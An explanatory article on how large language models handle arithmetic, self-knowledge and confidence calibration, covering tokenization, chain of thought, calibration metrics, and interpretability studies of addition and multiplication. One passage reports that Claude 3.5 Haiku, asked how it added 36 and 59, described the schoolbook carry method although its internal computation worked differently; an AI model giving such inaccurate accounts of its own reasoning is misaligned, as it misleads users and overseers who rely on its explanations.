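# Limits of large language models in arithmetic, self-knowledge and calibrated uncertainty

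## What a language model does when it answers, and how its confidence is scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, and developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next in a huge collection of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Such a system can draft contracts and explain theorems, but it can also get a digit wrong in the middle of a long product, assign 95% confidence to a false answer, or give a birthday for someone its training text never mentioned. These failures have different causes, but they all affect whether to rely on the answer. Models have improved so quickly that a failure rate means little without the model's name, the date and the test conditions, above all whether the model could write out its steps or use a calculator.

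### One token at a time

Before the network processes any text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In English, a token often matches a word. Text in other languages is split into more pieces. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. A long number usually becomes several tokens of one to three digits, and where it is split affects how well a model adds.

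The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers called blocks. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the number of blocks as 12 to 96 or more. Each block has two main parts, and each part adds its result to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that score as relevant, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers study the intermediate values, called activations, to find out what a model has computed at each stage. After the last block, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary.

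In a single pass, the network turns the input into probabilities for the next token. After the words "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A sampling step picks one token, often but not always the most likely, and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the output includes a marker that ends the response.

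Any given model has a fixed number of blocks, so a single pass allows the same number of successive steps for multiplying two twenty-digit numbers as for adding 7 and 5. The model also writes its output strictly from left to right, so if it begins an answer with the wrong digit, it cannot erase that digit and can only write a correction later.

### Written working and tools

A model can get more steps by writing intermediate results before its answer, because each result becomes input to the passes that follow. Researchers call this written working or chain of thought. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), an overview for engineers, describes the 2022 experiment that made the method famous. Google's PaLM model solved 17.9% of a set of school word problems under ordinary prompting and 56.9% when the prompt contained worked examples to imitate. The gain was small or negative on problems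 with only one arithmetic step, as one would expect if the benefit comes from the extra passes.

Developers now train models to write out their working by default, sometimes at great length. On one collection of competition mathematics problems that Türkoğlu cites, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens of output and solved 24.7%. Newer models have overtaken both. The two models differ in more than output length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of working, but it gives a sense of how many passes can now precede an answer. Türkoğlu also warns that a readable explanation does not prove an answer correct. The model generates its working by the same next-token process as the rest of its output, and the working can also contain errors.

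With tool use, an outside program does the calculation instead of the network. The model writes a command, such as a calculator call or a few lines of Python, the program runs it, and the result is added to the model's input as text. The calculator correctly computes whatever it receives, so the model only has to send the right calculation and copy the result accurately. This is much easier than long multiplication, so a test that allows tools measures a different ability from one that forbids them.

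### What training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each successive token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure does not check whether the text is true. A pretrained model can answer questions because its training text contains many questions followed by answers.

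Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, and it shapes how the model responds to users. Jurafsky and Martin describe three parts. Instruction tuning continues to train the model to predict text, using examples of requests with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to make responses like the chosen one more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and rewards correct answers.

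In one preference pair in Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The chosen response is a definition of the disease, and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing. This preference is sensible for malaria, since any large model has the information. But the pair doesn't show when the preference should stop applying, and a model trained on many such pairs could learn that admitting ignorance is generally the worse response.

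### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a model asked to add 457 and 3 outputs 460, a stated confidence of 99%, and an explanation that it began with the units column. A calculator can check the sum. The confidence is harder to check, because a single right answer is compatible with almost any level of confidence. Checking it requires collecting many answers given with 99% confidence and counting how many were right. The explanation is even harder to check, because the training text contains many descriptions of column addition, and the model could produce a fluent one regardless of how the network computed the sum.

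A model's abilities to calculate, judge its own reliability and describe its method can vary independently. It may calculate well but misjudge its reliability, or judge its reliability well but give a fictitious account of its method. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on self-monitoring, defines introspection as access to knowledge that comes from internal states and is unavailable to outside observers. By that standard, a plausible account of column addition is not evidence of introspection, because an outside observer could have written it.

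Confidence, too, takes more than one form. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate three. There are the probabilities that the network computes for its tokens, which multiply to give the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Two other measures of confidence are stated confidence, which is a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certainly" in the response, and behaviour, such as hedging or refusing. The product above is the probability of a particular wording, so two phrasings of the same fact divide the probability between them. Stated confidence avoids that problem, but a stated "99%" is itself a string of tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces it to agree with the internal probabilities, which most users don't see.

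Liu and colleagues distinguish ordinary calibration, in which a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, from what they call faithful calibration, in which the stated confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty. A model that writes "60%" when its internal signal is 60% is faithfully calibrated even if only 30% of such answers are correct.

### Ten answers, four ways to be confident

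The standard measures need two numbers for each answer: the confidence $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated if, among answers that receive confidence $p$, a share $p$ are right:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

The simplest summary over $N$ answers is the calibration gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence.

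$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)$$

The gap can hide errors that cancel, for example when a model is overconfident on history and equally underconfident on chemistry. Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against some of this. It sorts answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each:

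$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better.

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If a model gives ten answers, assigns 90% confidence to each, and gets six right, its calibration gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model instead assigns 60% to each of the same answers, the gap falls to zero and the Brier score to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four mistakes because it is the same for every answer.

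The missing quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two more patterns of confidence on the same ten answers show how the measures change.

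| Confidence on ten answers, six of them right | Gap | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% on the six right, 95% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The last model ranks its answers flawlessly and has the worst Brier score of the four. Its ECE also depends on the binning: 99% and 95% share a bin here, and finer bins that separated them would raise the figure to 0.39. (Ten answers keep the arithmetic short. A model whose every answer had a true 60% chance of being right would get exactly six out of ten only about a quarter of the time, so real tests need far more.)

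### Why one number is not enough

The Brier score responds to both qualities, and it splits into parts that show how. Group the answers by the confidence they received, and let $n_k$ be the number of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ their confidence, $a_k$ their accuracy and $a$ the accuracy overall. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

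The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second lowers the score when the model sorts answers into groups that differ in accuracy. The third depends only on how often the model is right, and is 0.24 at 60% accuracy. The model with 90% confidence in every answer has a penalty of 0.09 and no reduction from the second term, so its score is 0.33. The model with confidences of 80% and 40% has no penalty and a reduction of 0.04, so its score is 0.20.

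The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that misreporting confidence cannot improve the expected score. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected penalty for reporting confidence $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which is what the 60% model does.

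The accuracy term makes Brier scores hard to compare across tests. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random and reports 25% each time has an expected score of 0.1875. That is better than the 60% model's 0.24, though the guesser is right far less often. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1875 as its baseline. Brier scores are properly comparable only on the same questions, and even then the more accurate model usually has an advantage.

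Researchers disagree about which quality deserves priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because stated confidence is often on a distorted scale, and the distortion doesn't affect the ranking. The better choice depends on who uses the number. A person who reads one answer marked 90% needs calibration, while a company that sends the least certain tenth of answers to human reviewers needs only a good ranking. Poor calibration is also easier to fix from outside, because anyone with enough graded answers can discover that a model's "95%" answers are wrong and relabel them, whereas relabelling can't improve the ranking of a model that gives every answer 60%.

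AUROC is also flawed because it reflects both a model's self-monitoring and its skill at the task. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative from psychology, the M-ratio, which compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it should, given the model's performance on the task. They cite one study in which ranking the same models by AUROC and by M-ratio gave opposite orders.

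### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain, answering above some threshold and abstaining below it. With a threshold of 50%, the model that gives 80% to five answers and 40% to the other five would keep only the first five. Its accuracy on the questions it answers would rise from 60% to 80%, but two right answers would be withheld. The model with 60% on everything cannot improve its accuracy this way, because any threshold keeps all ten answers or none. For the model with 99% and 95%, a threshold of 97% would remove all four mistakes, but a user who took its numbers at face value and set the threshold at 90% would remove none of them. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the answered questions against the share of questions rejected, over all thresholds.

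A calibration test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and score a refusal as a random letter at 25% confidence. If they left refusals out, a model that refused mainly on hard questions would look better calibrated than it is.

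## How a model adds two short numbers in a single pass

The sum 4567 + 5432 is 9999, and 4567 + 5433 is 10000, so raising the last digit of one input by 1 can change every digit of the answer. A person adding on paper starts at the right and works out every carry before writing the leftmost digit. A language model that answers without writing out the steps starts at the left, so the pass that produces its first token has to account for carries from the rightmost digits.

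Most sums don't require tracking a carry across many columns. An incoming carry affects the next column to the left only if the two digits in the current column add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs. In a sum of random digits, each additional column a carry has to pass through therefore makes the chain ten times less likely. A procedure that looked only two or three columns ahead would get the leading digit of most random sums right but fail on 4567 + 5433, where the carry starts in the last column and passes through all the others.

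### Where the number is cut

How hard the problem is also depends on how the software splits the digits into tokens. GPT-3's vocabulary had a token for 710 but none for 711, an accident of which strings were common in the text used to build it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three from the left, and the first two generations of Meta's Llama models used one token per digit. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested whether the direction of grouping matters, using sums such as this one:

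| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped from the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| Grouped from the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

With grouping from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it, apart from carries. With grouping from the left, 830 + 352 gives 1182 and a carry makes it 1183, but the first token of the answer is only 118, and the 3 goes into the second token.

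Singh and Strouse inserted commas into numbers so that the digits were grouped from the right. On 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt and no written working, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the extra tokens did not cause the improvement.

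When the answer was longer than both inputs, GPT-3.5 with digits grouped from the left got only 8.25% of sums right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which falls in the next group, was wrong. Prompting the model to repeat the problem with commas before answering recovered most of the lost accuracy, so GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits in writing but did not do so within a single pass. These models are now outdated, and the effect was already weaker in a later GPT-4. Singh and Strouse also cite two studies from 2023 in which models did better when they wrote the sum backwards, last digit first.

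### Two paths to 95

Researchers study how a network computes a sum by changing its activations as it runs. In patching, they run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as their theory predicts. In ablation, they switch units off or fix them at an average value.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how 36 and 59 are added by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, made of 30 million simpler units called features. Many features are active for something a person can describe, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then followed how features influenced one another, from the two inputs to the answer.

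"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths in a model adding 36 and 59. On one, features for the approximate size of the inputs activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a lookup feature for 6 plus 9, which favours sums ending in 5. The model's last layers combine the two results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

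Neither path carries a 1. The path for rough size estimates the whole sum, so its estimate already includes the carry. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction and still pick out the right tens digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carry.

The lookup feature may seem like a detour, since a unit that responded to the sum directly would be simpler. But a unit of this kind can't detect a sum in one step. It adds a contribution $f(a)$ from the first number to a contribution $g(b)$ from the second, and it is active when the total is positive. A detector for sums of 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, and then

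$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)] > 0$$

At least one bracket on the right must be positive, so the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs an intermediate stage of narrower combinations, such as 6 + 9.

The same lookup feature was also active in text that contains no visible addition, including a table of astronomical measurements where an observation that started at minute 6 was due to end at minute 45, and citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the feature in the citation with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They also intervened on 36 + 59 itself. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. When they suppressed the final 9 instead, the model answered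 91, although 6 + 6 would predict 92.

This case study gives no figure for how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### Numbers as dials

A list of active features leaves open how the model stores a number in the first place. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In each model, the vector for a number $a$ is close to a combination of a straight line and four circles:

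$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. $B(a)$ holds nine numbers, and the matrix $C$ places them within the model's much longer vector. Each circle returns to its starting point after $T$ steps. The representation is called a helix because a helix is a circle stretched out along a line.

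On a dial, adding numbers means adding angles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock. In terms of the stored cosines and sines,

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\tfrac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\tfrac{2\pi b}{T}$$

For 36 + 59, the dial with period 10 turns 216° and then 324°. The total, 540°, is the same position as 180°, which is the digit 5. The dial with period 100 turns 129.6° and then 212.4°, ending at 342°, which is 95. In principle the large dial alone gives the answer, but one unit on it is only 3.6°, so a little noise can shift the reading to 94 or 96. One unit on the small dial is 36°, so the same noise is less likely to change the last digit. Claude similarly gets the rough size from one source and the last digit from another.

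In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

To test whether GPT-J depends on the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the first number changed, then inserted the fitted helix for the original number. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the model's raw score for the original answer by 7.21. Inserting the complete original activations raised the score by 8.34, so the helix's nine numbers produced about 86% of the full effect. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that 1% of the neurons in GPT-J's feed-forward networks were enough to complete 80% of the sums. When they replaced the inputs to those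 neurons with simple waves that had the helix's four periods, about three-quarters of the performance remained.

The central step, multiplying cosines and sines, is still a conjecture, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate it inside the network. They accept that the Clock may be one method among several. Their account is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, by far the most accurate of the three models, because they found that the helix for the sum influences its output less than it does in the other two.

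### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. They tested all four arithmetic operations on numbers that fit in a single token, which in Llama 3 8B means 0 to 1,000.

Researchers patched one component of the network at a time to find the part that does the arithmetic. When they kept this part of Llama 3 8B and set everything else to average values, the model retained 96% of its performance. This figure covers only problems the full model already solved. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were sufficient in the feed-forward networks of the later layers.

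Each of those neurons seemed to follow a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even or falls in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its rule, and together these increases give 158 the highest score. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

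They also asked why the method sometimes fails. When the model answered incorrectly, the relevant neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker than when it answered correctly, even though there were more of these neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. But they identified the types of rule by looking at patterns of activity, and counted a neuron as following a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule's pattern by more than 60%. A simpler description of the same neurons may therefore be possible.

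### One module for sums, months and hours

In May 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, described how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*). The model converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one pass. It does the same with weekdays and with hours on a 24-hour clock. It uses this method even though its vectors for the months lie on a circle, so it could plausibly find the answer by moving six steps around the circle.

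The evidence comes from patching activations between tasks, in all of which the two inputs combine at layer 18. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. The transfer also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. When they copied activations the other way, from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of trials and never gave a month.

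That count includes near misses in which the model outputs 114 instead of 14. This can happen because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds in calendar questions because those questions never require them.

When the model gave the wrong month, it had sometimes still computed the correct sum. For questions like "twenty months after October", patching recovered the correct total (here 30) in 63% of interventions, so the mistake came in converting the total back to a month. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model is right every time when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96. Further training on the task sharpened the existing circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

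Feucht and colleagues trace the shared addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. The neurons form separate clusters, each computing the sum on one dial. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls this a general-purpose addition module. But to steer the model's answers by setting the dials directly, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. A smaller change should be enough if later layers used only these circles, and Goodfire describes its account as incomplete.

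### Narrow rules or a reusable module?

The two teams studied successive versions of the same Llama model, and much of their disagreement is about how to describe a neuron. The first account describes thousands of narrow rules, and the second a module of 28 neurons. A neuron that is active whenever a sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 is a heuristic in the first account and part of the period-5 cluster in the second. Enough neurons of this kind, with different remainders, determine the position of a dial. Neurons that respond to a range of results serve roughly the same function as the large dial.

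The accounts differ on whether the model reuses its addition rules outside written sums, and the evidence favours Goodfire's account. Activations from a question about August produce the right number for "a + b =" more often than not. They would have no sensible effect if the rules belonged to the format of a written sum. Claude's feature for 6 plus 9 is another example of reuse, found in a different model with a different method. Each rule seems to respond to a narrow set of numbers but apply across many contexts.

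Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers to reproduce Llama's arithmetic, so 28 neurons in one layer can only be part of it. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) also found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3. Llama reads 347 as a single token, so the network itself has to split the number into digits. For the prompt 347 + 231, where the correct answer is 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, and the model answered 573. In Llama 3 8B, such a swap changed exactly the intended digit in 51% of trials for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups are also far from compact, taking in about 60% of the neurons per layer in the 8B model.

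These mechanisms are not a fully general procedure for addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites experiments in which models that were good at ordinary sums did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Llama 3.1 8B in effect adds modulo 12 when it answers questions about months, but Feucht and colleagues found that it fails when asked directly for arithmetic modulo 12. At present, the best description of the mechanism is a calculator with a limited range, built from overlapping approximate rules and shared by many tasks.

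### Past three digits

Almost all of these experiments used numbers below 1,000. A longer sum takes several passes, one for each token of the answer, and each pass needs the carry from tokens the model has not yet written. The accounts imply different failures on these longer sums.

If a model relied only on rules for particular ranges of numbers, its accuracy on long sums would depend on how well its training text covered them, and its errors would be scattered. If it could instead reuse one module for each group of three digits, it would get most groups right, and the weak point would be the carry between them. Grouped from the right, 4567 + 5433 becomes 4 567 + 5 433. The first token of the answer is 10 if 567 + 433 reaches 1,000, and 9 if it falls even one short. A rough estimate settles most carries, because 300 + 400 is clearly below 1,000 and 800 + 700 is clearly above it, but it can't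 distinguish 999 from 1,000. For two random groups of three digits, the sum falls between 995 and 1,004 about once in a hundred times. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found suggest a similar weakness at every column, but their main experiments used only sums without carries.

GPT-3.5's errors fit the second expectation better. Singh and Strouse found 25 wrong answers in 1,300 sums when digits were grouped from the right. In 24 of them, the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next group arrives, was off by one. Accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries. This would also make sense if the model uses rough size to determine most carries, because accuracy would then depend on how close a group's sum is to 1,000. The match is indirect because GPT-3.5 is a closed model and the mechanisms were traced in other models.

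A network can learn to carry reliably. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication with a blank position before each digit of the answer. The model stores the incoming carry explicitly in that position. According to the paper, large pretrained models lack such a mechanism because their training data never forced them to develop one.

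## Why long multiplication is hard for a model to learn

When a model adds two numbers, each column of the answer depends on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Count the positions in each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 1234 has $a_0 = 4$ and $a_3 = 1$. Column $k$ of the product then collects all the one-digit products whose positions add up to $k$:

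$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

The digit in that column is $c_k$, and $r_k$ is the carry into the next one:

$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad r_{-1} = 0$$

The brackets round the fraction down to a whole number. For 1234 × 5678, the columns are:

| Column $k$ | Products | $s_k$ | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
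|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom row up, give 7,006,652. The thousands digit depends on the four products in column 3, more than in any other column, and on a carry that depends on six more products. The carries are also larger than in addition. In 9999 × 9999, column 3 carries 35 into the next column.

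As in addition, a carry from any column can reach the leading digit, but the rough size of the factors usually determines it. The last digit of 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652 depends only on 4 × 8. Rough size and last digit were enough for Claude to add 36 and 59, but they don't determine the middle digits of a long product. Raising any one of the eight input digits by 1 changes the thousands digit of 7,006,652, while only two of those changes affect the final 2 and only two affect the 7 in the millions place.

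### One network, trained two ways

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the same type of network as the language models discussed so far, to multiply four-digit numbers without written working. The researchers gave every digit its own token and had the networks write each answer from the last digit to the first, so neither awkward token boundaries nor the direction of the carries could explain a failure. The training set had 80,800 problems, about one in a thousand of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

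A network with two layers got at most 1% of the products right, and one with 12 layers did no better. Accuracy levelled off after 13 passes through the training data and was the same after 60. Yet about 81% of the individual digits were correct. If the errors had been independent and spread evenly over the eight digits, about 19% of the answers would have been right, so the mistakes probably cluster in a few positions.

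Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer network on the same problems using a method called implicit chain of thought. The network solved all 1,000 test problems, also without writing out its working.

Implicit chain of thought starts with written working and gradually removes it. An early version, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to predict the internal activations of a teacher network that wrote out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler procedure in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. For 12 × 34, the network first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then delete the first token of the working from the training examples, continue training, and repeat until only the question and answer remain. At each stage, the network has to compute internally what it no longer writes,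 while the rest of the working still guides it.

With this method, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The written working for such a product takes 246 tokens. On seven-digit numbers, results were worse when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8, or when they deleted from the end of the working. To multiply two eleven-digit numbers, the model still needed some of the steps.

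### How the successful network multiplies

Bai and colleagues compared the two versions of their network by changing one input digit at a time and measuring how the score of each output digit changed. In the successful network, the output digits responded to the input digits they depend on in the column formula. In the other network, the middle output digits did not respond to some of the input digits they depend on.

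The successful network builds its links with attention heads, parts of an attention layer that each draw on their own selection of earlier tokens. In the first layer, each head draws on just two digits, one from each factor, and outputs a weighted average of their vectors. Each pair of digits gives a different average, so the average can represent the pair's product. The network stores this average at the current position. When it later writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the products it needs from the positions that hold them.

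To compute the hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678, the network needs 2×8, 3×7 and 4×6. It has stored 2×8 at the position of the 8 in 5678, and 3×7 and 4×6 at the position of the 6. The products 3×8 and 4×7, which it needs for the carry, are stored at the first digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues call this pattern an attention tree because, in a diagram, the answer digit branches to a few storage positions and each of these branches to pairs of input digits. They aren't certain how 4×8 enters the calculation, but it has only a small effect on the hundreds digit.

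The products still have to be added. The quantity to look for is the running sum from the table,

$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}$$

because its last digit is the answer digit and the rest is the carry. Bai and colleagues searched for it with probes, simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses, so this result alone doesn't prove that the running sum matters.

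The successful network also represents digits by their positions on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, much as larger models do when they add. In a three-dimensional projection, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a second, parallel one. The failed network's activations have no obvious pattern.

### The digits that training never reaches

Under standard training, the network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer. It later learned the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits in columns 3 to 6. The training algorithm kept adjusting the weights in response to errors in those four digits, but the errors stopped shrinking. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small adjustment improves, although a much better setting exists.

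Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that small transformers trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit also learned from both ends inward. They propose that a network first learns the statistically strongest links between input and output digits, and that some links become detectable only after it has learned others. They tested this on sums of four numbers, where networks learn the leading digit first. When they replaced the thousands digit of the answers with a random one, the network also failed to learn the lower digits. Digits may depend on one another less in multiplication. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes the answer digits of five-digit by one-digit products as learned semi-independently.

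When a model learns to multiply two four-digit numbers, it has few strong links to start from between single-digit products and the middle digits of the answer. The digit in column 3, for example, depends on four such products and a carry, so knowing one product does little to predict the digit while the other three and the carry are unknown.

If the missing piece is the running sum, teaching it directly should repair the network. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear formula to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained its output $z_k$ to match the running sum in every column. They added the squared error to the usual objective of predicting the next token. For one head, the combined objective is

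$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term, which they averaged over the two heads. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without seeing written working at any stage. It again learned the ends first, but this time it continued inward, and column 5 came last. It also formed a similar attention tree.

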